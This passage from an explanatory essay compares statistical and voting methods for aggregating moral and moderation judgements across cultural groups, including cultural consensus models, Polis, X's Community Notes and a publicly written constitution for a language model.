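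The analyst then weights each rater's answers by competence, using the formula from the Dawid–Skene model. Kofi's vote weighs 2.94, Lena's 2.20 and Mai's 1.10. Kofi would outvote either of the others alone but narrowly lose to both together.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. With only four of the students, two of whom knew little, it still got 37 right. Its one error with all 41 students was to accept that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which most of them believed. The method finds the answers that people share, including shared mistakes. That is a weakness in a quiz, but it matters less when the aim is only to learn what a culture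 considers acceptable.

### Testing for a single consensus

These calculations assume that everyone follows the same answer key. A rater who follows a different one looks incompetent, just as raters from a dissenting culture look inaccurate in the Dawid–Skene model. But cultural consensus theory includes a test of this assumption.

The analyst makes a table of the corrected agreement (2 × share − 1) between every pair of raters and calculates its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement pattern one underlying dimension explains. If there is one answer key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second (at least three times, by a common rule of thumb), the rest should be small and decline slowly, and no rater should have a negative competence. For the 41 students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5, and all the competences were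 positive.

Romney and colleagues also applied the test to answers from an earlier study in Guatemala, in which 24 people sorted 27 diseases. There was a clear consensus about which diseases are contagious, with the first dimension accounting for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. For answers about which diseases need "hot" or "cold" medicine, a traditional distinction, the first two dimensions accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 respondents had negative values on the first. The researchers concluded that these people did not share a coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicine.

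The ratio of the eigenvalues can be misleading on its own. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, applied the test to 19 US Senate votes on issues that mattered to trade unions. The two parties voted in opposite ways, so one dimension accounted for nearly all the agreement, and the first eigenvalue was 25 times the second. That ratio alone would suggest overwhelming consensus, but more than half of the senators had negative competences.

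A smaller group that only partly disagrees with the majority is harder to detect. In the earlier example of 80 raters from a larger group and 20 from a smaller one, each group was unanimous, but the two groups disagreed on 30 of 100 posts. The corrected agreement between the groups is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The first two eigenvalues are 84 and 16, a ratio of 5.25, and nobody has a negative competence. By the rule of thumb, these raters share a single standard, and by a slightly wider margin than the students did. A model with one answer key would give members of the larger group a competence of about 0.99 and members of the smaller group about 0.50. Its answer key would match the larger group's judgement on all 30 disputed posts.

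An analyst who looked at the remaining eigenvalues would notice the problem, because the 16 stands out when all the others are zero. With real raters, who also disagree within their groups, a small second group would stand out less. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, warn that an additional culture may not show up as a separate dimension if it is small or its answers closely resemble another culture's.

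### Models with several answer keys

If there are several standards, an analyst can look for them with a mixture model. The analyst picks a number of groups and assigns people to them at random. The software works out each group's typical answers, moves each person to the group whose answers fit that person best, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst then compares solutions with different numbers of groups, using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

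Mueller and Veinott found four groups in the Senate votes without using party affiliation. Two groups were all Republicans and one was all Democrats. The fourth had 14 Democrats, one independent and one Republican. The two Republican groups differed on three votes and the two Democratic groups on five, so a comparison by party alone would have missed these differences.

They also reanalysed the Guatemalan data on hot and cold medicine and found two groups where the original test had found no consensus. The groups agreed about 13 diseases and disagreed about 14. Among the disputed diseases, one group tended to favour hot medicine for the contagious ones and cold medicine for the rest, while the other group did the reverse. These two standards nearly cancelled out in the pooled answers. For measles, smallpox, mumps and rubella, 13 of the 23 people said that the disease did not need cold medicine,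 which looks like guessing. The model sorted people only by their answers about medicine, so the link with contagion is some evidence that the groups are real, though with so few people they remain uncertain.

Ratings on a scale need a more elaborate model, because people also differ in how they use the scale. Anders and colleagues convert ratings to a scale without end points and describe them as

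rating = scale habit × (group's answer + error) + shift habit

typical size of the error = rater's imprecision × item's difficulty for that group

A rater whose scale habit is large spreads ratings towards the ends of the scale, and one whose shift habit is positive rates everything higher. Difficulty can vary by group, so an item may have an obvious answer in one culture and a debatable one in another. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) presents a similar model for scales with a few ordered options, and *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* introduces software for finding the groups.

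Anders and colleagues choose the number of groups by fitting the model with one group, then two, and so on. They simulate new ratings from each fitted model and keep the smallest number of groups for which the simulated eigenvalues resemble the real ones. They tested this on artificial ratings of 30 items by three cultures of 20 raters each. The model put all 60 raters in the right group, and its estimates of each culture's answers correlated with the true ones at 0.94 or higher. In other simulations it recovered cultures with as few as 6 members when there were 30 items, or 25 members when there were 9 items. These are best cases, because the researchers generated the artificial ratings with the same model they used to analyse them.

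The model corrects for individual response styles but not for one that a whole culture shares. Anders and colleagues have to assume that raters' habits of shifting their scores up or down average out to zero within each group, because otherwise the model couldn't separate a shared habit of scoring harshly from a strict cultural standard.

### Letting the data set the number of groups

Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, extended the model to estimate how many groups are needed to account for the ratings, so the number doesn't have to be fixed in advance. In principle it can be any number, but they capped it to keep the calculation manageable.

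Gürkan and Suchow also changed how the model represents a culture's answers. Earlier versions store a separate answer for each item, so they cannot make a specific prediction about a new one. The new version describes each item by an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that gives similar items similar numbers. For each culture, the model learns how much weight to put on each number. It can then predict how that culture would rate an item that none of its members has seen.

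Gürkan and Suchow applied such a model to 40 datasets, 33 of which contain first impressions of faces, such as how trustworthy or smart someone looks. The others cover jokes, leaders, risks and healthy food. Allowing several groups raised the average share of variation in ratings that the model explained from 33% to 41%, and made predictions more accurate in 32 of the 40 datasets. The average number of groups was 4.82, and a single group was never the best description.

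That last result is weaker evidence of cultural difference than it seems. The count includes any group with at least one member, and the model found five groups in ratings of hair colour and two in ratings of age, where almost everyone belonged to the same one. The count also depends on the rest of the model. For ratings of leaders by 210 people, the full model found six or seven groups (both numbers appear in the paper). Without the adjustment for scale habits, it found only one, though we might have expected more, since the model would have to account for differences in scale use in some other way. It found ten without the adjustment for competence.

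The groups in the leadership data also didn't match demographic categories. The model may be detecting shared views that demographics miss, but a platform worried about its Indian raters can't assume that one of the inferred groups represents them. None of the 40 datasets covers moral judgements, so it is unclear how many groups the method would find in such data.

### Machine-learning methods that keep disagreement

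Researchers who train software on human judgements have their own ways to avoid reducing every item to a majority label. The simplest is a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. In the earlier example of 100 raters from three countries, the soft label would be 41% unacceptable, and software trained on it would learn to give similar acts a similar figure. A soft label shows how large the minority is but not who belongs to it, so the figure would also be 41% if opinion were split 41 to 59 in every country.

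Rater-level models predict each rater's judgement separately. They typically combine a shared component that represents the text with a component for each rater, learned from that person's past answers. Parappan and Henao (2026) point out in *Labels have Human Values* that such models do poorly at predicting the judgements of people who weren't in the training data.

Jury learning, a method from 2022, builds on rater-level models by letting the user choose whose judgements count. The user describes a jury, for example 12 people with four from each of three countries. The software draws raters who fit the description, predicts how each would judge the item and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats this with different draws so that the result doesn't depend on a few individuals.

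Another approach is to group raters or judgements by values and make a prediction for each group. Parappan and Henao offer three ways to form the groups: clustering the reasons people give for their judgements, using an established list of values, or using characteristics such as country, age and ethnicity as a stand-in for values.

The table shows what each method would output for the act in the three-country example if its predictions were perfect.

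| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Acceptable |
| Soft label | 41% unacceptable |
| Rater-level model | 100 separate predictions: 41 "unacceptable" and 59 "acceptable" |
| Jury with four seats for each country | 57% unacceptable on average, so the act fails |
| Jury with eight seats for A and two each for B and C | 43% unacceptable on average, so the act passes |
| Separate predictions by country | 30% in A, 60% in B and 80% in C |
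| Consensus model with several answer keys | One answer for each inferred group, which may not match the countries |

### How accurate are the predictions for each group?

A model can be accurate overall and still predict a small group's judgements badly. Parappan and Henao therefore measured accuracy overall and within groups. They also trained their model to be calibrated for each group. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of "unsafe" to a set of judgements by Indian raters, about 70% of those judgements should be "unsafe".

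The model represents each group by a list of numbers that it adds to its representation of the text, so the same text can produce different predictions for different groups. Training penalizes the model when its predictions for a group don't match how often that group chose each answer. The penalty is larger for groups whose answers differ most from the overall pattern.

Two of the datasets, DICES-990 (chatbot replies) and DIVE (generated images), have groups based on raters' characteristics. The accuracy measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen judgement from a higher category than to one from a lower category. Guessing would score 0.5.

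| Method | DICES-990, overall | DICES-990, average of 14 groups | DIVE, overall | DIVE, average of 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Rater-level model, averaged over raters | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Text plus a description of the group | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Value calibration | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The spread in accuracy across groups limits how far any one group can fall below the average. For value calibration on DICES-990, the standard deviation across the 14 groups rounds to 0.00, so no group can be more than about 0.02 below the average. On DIVE it is 0.02, so one of the ten groups could be as much as 0.07 below. These groups are broad and overlapping, such as women, Indians and people with a college education. Accuracy could still be much lower for a combination such as older Indian women without a degree.

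The comparison is unfair to rater-level models because Parappan and Henao averaged the predictions for all raters before scoring them, which removes the differences between people that such models are meant to predict. For DICES-990, they also tested the methods on new conversations but not on new raters, so the results don't show how well any method predicts the judgements of people outside the panel.

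Value calibration also came closest to the ratings of people who disagreed with the majority on an item. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.68 on DICES-990, compared with 0.58 for majority labels, and 0.61 on DIVE, compared with 0.51. However, a model that always chose the middle of the scale would score at least 0.5. The measure also counts anyone who disagreed on an item, whatever their culture, so it is only indirect evidence about cultural minorities.

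The largest gains came from grouping judgements by values. Parappan and Henao used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security, and accuracy on a dataset of everyday moral situations rose from 0.72 with majority labels to 0.89. But they had a language model assign the values after giving it the situation, the person's stance and the explanation, so the groups may contain clues to the judgement being predicted. Clustering people's reasons raises a similar problem, because someone's reason for a judgement often reveals the judgement.

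### Training a chatbot on all the ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping disagreement in the training data changes how a chatbot behaves. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 replies had about three raters each, and raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies.

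The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies.

| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each reply | −0.158 |
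| One rater's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging worked nearly as well, even though it also reduces each reply's ratings to one number. Majority voting may do worse mainly because it discards the strength of people's judgements, not because it discards their disagreement. The methods also used different amounts of data. There were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings, but at most 1,761 when each reply gets a single rating, and probably fewer than 300 unanimous replies.

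The experiment used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the trained models' replies, and didn't measure whether those models reflected the views of minority raters. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied the same standard regardless of whose ratings a model was trained on. If a minority considered some blunt replies harmless, a model that followed their view would get a worse score. Men in the study rated replies as less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, but that doesn't mean they reflected the whole panel's views more faithfully.

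The demographic results show that the choice of raters can affect a chatbot's behaviour. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. But each model still gives one reply to a prompt, so training on everyone's ratings blends their standards instead of keeping them apart.

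### Small groups and individual people

Consensus models need raters who have judged the same items, and many datasets have too few such raters. If Ali and colleagues distributed replies evenly and at random, two participants had about a 1 in 70 chance of rating any of the same replies. Estimates are still rough when raters share a batch of 15 posts, as in CREHate. Two raters who would agree on 70% of posts in the long run could easily agree on 60% or 80% of a batch. The estimated product of their competences would be 0.2 or 0.6 instead of the true 0.4.

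Each group also needs enough raters per item. Romney and colleagues calculated that if the average competence is 0.6, at least 11 raters are needed to settle 95% of true-or-false items with 95% confidence. The average correlation between raters is roughly the square of their average competence, so the agreement among CREHate's Singaporean raters (an alpha of 0.344) suggests a competence of about 0.6. CREHate has only five Singaporean raters per post, which is probably too few to establish a separate Singaporean standard for most disputed posts, although judgements of hate speech don't meet all the theory's assumptions, since some posts are much harder to judge than others.

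Embeddings can partly compensate for sparse data by borrowing information from similar items. When Gürkan and Suchow trained their model on 10% of the leaders in their dataset, it explained 17% of the variation in ratings, about half as much as with the full training data. Borrowing works less well for a group that hardly appears in the data. Parappan and Henao trained a model on groups formed from people's reasons and tested its calibration on groups based on Schwartz's values. The model was well calibrated for the common values but not for the rarest ones. They couldn't test one value, stimulation, because it accounted for fewer than 0.1% of the judgements and those were all the same.

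An accurate estimate for a group can still misrepresent its members. If 60% of people in country B call an act unacceptable, a chatbot that assumes every user from B shares that view will be wrong about 40% of them. Parappan and Henao warn against using cultural or demographic groups in ways that reinforce stereotypes.

Grouping judgements instead of people reduces this risk. One of Parappan and Henao's examples asks whether to wake a boyfriend who sleeps too long. A judgement based on a duty of care supports waking him, while one based on his autonomy opposes it. The same person could put care first in this case and autonomy first in another. The multicultural consensus models assign each person to a single culture, although Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that people belong to several cultures and may follow different norms in different settings. But grouping by values has its own difficulty,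 because the values to apply must be identified before the software can make a prediction.

### When a platform needs one answer

A platform can sometimes apply several standards at once. It could hide a post from users in country C, where 80% call it unacceptable, and leave it up in country A, where 30% do. It would still have to decide whether to apply one rule to the divided population of country B or a separate rule to each of its two religious communities. Statistical tests can show that the communities answer differently, but not whether they should have different rules.

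Some decisions, such as whether to delete a post worldwide, have to be the same for everyone. The platform then has to combine the separate answers for each culture, which means choosing whose views count, just as it does when it weights raters. Jury learning makes that choice explicit because someone has to set the number of jury seats for each group. Predicting each juror's vote more accurately wouldn't help the platform decide how many seats each country should have.

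## Do rules that reward agreement across groups protect minorities?

A platform that acts only on what every group accepts does not have to decide how many seats each culture gets. Some online consultations work this way, and so does the fact-checking system on the social network X. These rules protect a minority from some of what a majority would impose, if the software recognises the minority as a group. They do little to help a minority get something that nobody else wants.

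### The Polis score

Polis is an open-source web application for public consultations, which people in Taiwan used to debate how to regulate Uber. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software then sorts them into opinion groups by their votes alone, so nobody has to state a nationality or religion. According to Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) in *Polis*, it drops anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes, places the rest on a two-dimensional map, tries dividing the map into two to five clusters, and keeps the number of clusters that separates people most cleanly.

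Each statement then gets a score called group-informed consensus:

score = product over all groups of (agreements in the group + 1) ÷ (votes in the group + 2)

Each factor estimates the probability that a random member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half for a group that hasn't voted yet and stop a few votes from producing 0% or 100%. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

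Suppose there are two groups, of 100 and 10 people, and everyone votes.

| Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Pooled support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular in both groups | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Popular only in the larger group | 95 of 100 | 2 of 10 | 88% | 0.24 |
| Popular only in the smaller group | 20 of 100 | 10 of 10 | 27% | 0.19 |

The first score is 81/102 × 9/12, or about 0.60, and the second is 96/102 × 3/12, or about 0.24. The second statement has more support overall but scores far lower, which is the purpose of the rule. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring high even when every other group supports it unanimously.

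This protection depends on how the software groups participants. Suppose the ten people are a religious community whose members disagree about economics, and most of the statements are about economics. The software might then find two groups of 55, with five members of the community in each. The first statement would score 0.62 and the second 0.75, the same order as a majority vote. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups. The limit of five groups is also a problem when a consultation includes more than five communities, because some will have to share a group.

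### How Community Notes separates appeal from viewpoint

The largest test of this kind of rule is X's Community Notes. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Raters judge whether a note is useful and well supported, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about moral questions.

X originally used majority rule to decide which notes to show. In March 2022 it switched to a "bridging" algorithm, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, document. The algorithm codes the ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and fits this model:

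predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers viewpoints from the ratings, giving each rater and each note a position on a single line. The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Suppose 90 equally lenient raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. All 90 rate the first note helpful and all ten rate it unhelpful, so its average rating is 0.90. The model can fit these ratings as 0.5 from everyone, plus 0.5 for raters at +1 and minus 0.5 for raters at −1. A second note averages 0.75 from each group, so viewpoint explains none of its rating. The second note therefore has more appeal (0.75 against 0.5, counting the baseline), although the first would win a majority vote by a larger margin. The real model also penalises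 large values, and it penalises appeal five times as heavily as viewpoint, so it tends to attribute support to shared viewpoint where it can. X shows the notes with the most appeal, subject to further checks.

### Disputed topics

X shows few of the notes that people write. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. Of the notes arguing that a post was misleading, 12% reached "helpful" status, 3% were found unhelpful, and the other 85% never got enough agreement for either. In all 13 countries they studied, the line along which the algorithm places viewpoints matched the main political divide, so the algorithm does seem to find the disagreement it was designed to bridge.

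It follows that notes on politically divisive subjects appear less often.

| Election | Election notes that X showed | All notes that X showed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams and impersonation, the figure was 39%. Partisans may write worse notes, so the lower rates for elections don't prove that X withheld good ones. But some of the notes it didn't show were certainly accurate. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false 2026 rumour that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, and X showed none of them.

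Placing viewpoints on a single line also misses some disagreements. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 213 million ratings and gave each rater and note two coordinates instead of one. The second coordinate clearly improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first coordinate as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

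They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second axis to the model wouldn't be enough to get these divisive notes published, because their estimated appeal is low with or without it, and some may be less helpful. But the one-axis model doesn't capture the fact that people at one end of the second axis found them helpful. X could use that information to require agreement across both divides, which would block more notes, or across either one, which would let more through.

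If a cultural minority's members are spread across left and right, the model's single axis does not capture their shared viewpoint. Their objections can then lower a note's appeal only in proportion to their numbers, much as they would lower an average. If such a minority makes up 2% of raters, a rule that rewards agreement between left and right gives it no special protection.

Raters aren't typical users either. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority casts a disproportionate share of the ratings and is substantially more politically polarised than others. Newcomers can't write notes until their ratings have matched the algorithm's eventual result on at least five notes. This keeps out trolls, but presumably also delays people whose views often differ from the consensus. The share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March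 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025).

### Small language communities

A bridging rule needs raters on both sides of a divide, and a small language community may not have them. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, counted 671,358 notes in 79 languages over ten months, 62% of them in English. Only 391 were in Hindi, although India is one of the countries that post most on X. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no note rated helpful.

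That last figure is less serious than it sounds, because 34 languages had ten notes or fewer. At a publication rate of 7%, a language with ten notes would have none published almost half the time by chance. Publication rates in larger language communities don't follow a simple pattern. X showed 24% of Serbian notes and 16.5% of Turkish notes, compared with 8% of English and 6% of Polish notes.

Andreou and Sirivianos offer a way to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of having too few raters. In their data, X published 7.8% of notes in Greek and 10.9% of notes worldwide. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, about half the usual number. When they reweighted the Greek notes to match the worldwide distribution of ratings per note, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, with a margin of error that includes the worldwide rate. Of ten language communities, only Hindi remained below the worldwide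 rate after this adjustment, at 9.3%.

Most of the Greek shortfall seems to come from having too few raters, not from how the algorithm treats their ratings. The adjustment may somewhat overstate the effect of having too few raters, because notes get more ratings once they are published. X also uses separate models that are meant to make publication easier in smaller communities, but the model for language groups didn't determine the status of any of the 149 Greek notes that X published.

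### Rules for an AI model, written by the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used the Polis score to choose principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Anthropic trained its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles for choosing between possible replies, and the researchers wanted to know what would happen if the public wrote it.

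The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it, and they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, offensive or unclear. Polis found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants.

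The researchers ranked the statements by score and stopped when they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. To pass with two groups, a statement needs roughly 85% agreement in both, or 72% in one if the other agrees unanimously. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

Many of the principles that passed are hard to object to. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and others are to choose the least scary or the most acceptable one. The statements that failed included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Omitting both is even-handed, but individual and collective interests will still conflict in some cases, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

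Four of Anthropic's 58 principles required the model to avoid replies that might offend people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. None of the 75 principles produced by the American public sample does this, although one encourages acceptance of people of all races and religions. Perhaps no participant proposed such a rule, but the public list still gives non-Americans less explicit protection.

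Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, especially for disability, which one of the public principles mentions. But a test for stereotypes doesn't measure whether a model reflects the judgements of minorities. On a survey of political opinions, the public model's answers matched those of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, less closely than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the public model declining more often to give an opinion, probably because the public list emphasizes impartiality so heavily.

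The experiment didn't directly test whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey drew on people worldwide, which addresses the problem of an all-American sample but not whether models follow their principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. That is a fair description of how it treats other groups, though not quite of how it treats the two opinion groups, since neither could pass a statement without substantial support from the other. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10% of each opinion group, and all its members reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution. A minority spread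 evenly over both groups would need to make up about 15% of participants to block such a statement. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so we can't tell how often this happened.

### What only the minority wants

Even a minority that the software recognises can only block statements, not pass its own. In the table of Polis scores, the statement that all ten members of the smaller group support scores 0.19, lower than the statement the larger group would impose on them, and a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both.

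How much a veto protects a minority depends on what happens when the groups disagree. On Community Notes, the post stays up without a note. If a post misrepresents a religious ritual, a correction might matter a great deal to the people who practise the ritual but seem pointless to everyone else, in which case X won't show the correction. Similarly, a platform that removes posts only when all groups agree will leave up an insult that only its targets recognise. If the platform instead kept a post only when all groups accepted it, the targets could get the insult removed, but every other group could also get any post it disliked removed.

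### Other rules on one example

Some rules give a minority more than a veto but leave other people worse off. Suppose 100 people have to decide how strictly a chatbot should filter jokes about religion, from 0 (no filter) to 10. The chatbot has a separate setting for each of ten kinds of joke. Eighty people want a 2 on every setting, and twenty want a 9 on every setting.

| Rule | Result | Larger group's average distance from its wish | Smaller group's average distance | Average over all 100 people |
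|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Maximin | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Random dictator | 2 with 80% probability, 9 with 20% | 1.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Proportional | 2 on eight settings, 9 on two | 1.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

The median is the middle answer when everyone's wishes are put in order. On average, it leaves people closest to their wishes, and nobody can gain by exaggerating, since the median stays at 2 even if the smaller group asks for 10. But the smaller group loses on all ten settings, and would still lose on every one if it had 49 members.

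Maximin picks the result that is best for whoever ends up worst off. It gives the two groups equal weight regardless of their sizes, so one person who wanted a 9 would move the result as far as twenty do. It also rewards exaggeration. If the smaller group asks for a 10, the result rises to 6, and the larger group then has a reason to ask for a 0. Maximin also assumes that a gap of 3.5 points is equally bad for everyone, which is doubtful if people use rating scales differently.

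The random-dictator rule lets one person drawn by lot decide, so each group's chance of winning is proportional to its size. Nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences, because whoever is drawn gets exactly what they asked for. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier objections that the rule leaves too much to chance and that one person's preferences shouldn't settle major social questions. If a single draw decided all ten settings, the smaller group would get either all of them or none. With a separate draw for each setting, it would get two on average but would still have an 11% chance of getting none.

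A proportional rule guarantees the smaller group two of the ten settings. If its members minded some kinds of joke more than others, they could choose the two settings that mattered most to them and do better than the averages in the table suggest. However, someone has to define the groups and decide what counts as one setting. A group with 4% of the population would probably get none of the ten. The rule also can't help with a one-off decision, such as whether to delete a particular post.

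A rule that requires agreement across groups might lead to a compromise here or to no decision. If people accept any setting within four points of the one they want, both groups accept a 5 or a 6. If they accept only settings within three points, no setting is acceptable to both groups, and the chatbot keeps its existing filter.

### When do people think the majority should decide?

People's views about fair procedures are some guide to choosing between these rules. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (Bor, Mazepus and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Denmark, Hungary, India, Russia and the United States. Participants read about groups of people who wanted different things and had to make a joint decision. They judged whether the group should vote, reach a consensus, let a leader decide or leave it to chance. Some of the groups included a vulnerable minority, meaning a smaller number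 of people with more at stake than the majority.

Participants in all five countries generally preferred a vote when the scenario didn't include a vulnerable minority, and support for voting was greater in the more democratic countries. When the scenario did include one, support for voting fell in every country and participants preferred consensus. This is some evidence that concern for vulnerable minorities isn't peculiar to Western democracies, though five countries are a small sample and the decisions were hypothetical. Consensus here presumably means that people talk until everyone can accept the result, which is quite different from multiplying percentages.

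The participants changed their minds because of what the minority had at stake. Polis and Community Notes don't record what people have at stake, because everyone gets one vote on a statement or note however much it affects them. Huang and colleagues also gave equal weight to every statement that passed the cut-off, though they acknowledged that some principles probably mattered more to people than others.

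## Does seeing or discussing other people's judgements reduce the deviation?

Discussion lets people explain what they have at stake, which a vote can't record. It can also lead to social learning, which means changing one's judgement after seeing or discussing other people's. In most experiments, social learning brings the judgements of a group's members closer together, at least those they state publicly, though the verdict a group agrees on can differ from what its members privately think. There is much less evidence that social learning narrows gaps between cultures.

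### Agreement, representation and understanding

In the earlier example, 80 people want a chatbot's filter for jokes about religion set to 2 out of 10, and 20 want it set to 9. The table shows some ways a discussion between them could end.

| Result of the discussion | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has moved | 2 | 9 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Everyone has moved halfway to the average | 2.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
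| Only the smaller group has moved | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Only the larger group has moved | 5.5 | 9 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

The last three results all halve the gap but produce very different averages, so a researcher who measured only the gap would call them equally successful. Even if nobody changes their judgement, people may still understand better why the others disagree, and no measure of deviation would detect that gain.

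When everyone moves halfway to the average, the smaller group moves 2.8 points and the larger group 0.7. The smaller group moves further only because it started further from the average. So if minorities move more than majorities in a discussion, that alone doesn't show that anyone pressured them. A change in the overall average is better evidence of pressure, although good arguments could also cause it.

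Discussion can also make a panel less representative. If the twenty people represent a religious community that wants a 9, and they leave the discussion wanting a 5.5, the panel no longer reports what the community thinks. Supporters of deliberation often use a different standard. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the Deliberative Poll to estimate what a population would think if it had heard the arguments and had time to consider them. By that standard, a panel that moves away from the latest opinion survey may be getting closer to the right figure. Checking this directly would require a second sample of the population to deliberate as well.

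### Estimates with a known answer

Factual estimates are easier to study than value judgements, because researchers can compare them with the truth. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had students in Zurich estimate quantities such as crime figures several times. The answers of students who saw other people's estimates between rounds converged, and these students became more confident, but as a group they became no more accurate.

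In 2017, however, Joshua Becker and colleagues found that the average estimate improved in networks where each person saw the answers of a few others and everyone was equally visible. People whose first estimates were accurate tended to revise them less, so the average moved towards their answers. When everyone could see one central person's answer, the group moved towards it, whether or not it was accurate.

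Researchers cannot run this test on value judgements because there is no true figure to compare them with. The improvement in networks depends on accurate people being harder to sway. But someone may keep their view on abortion because of religious conviction, high status or a habit of ignoring advice, and none of these makes the judgement correct. Researchers can test whether people converge, whether they still hold the new view in private, and whether the result matches the views of a population.

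### Conforming to a visible majority

The classic conformity experiments also used a question with an obvious answer. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, about a third of the answers in these trials matched the actors' wrong answer, and three quarters of participants conformed at least once.

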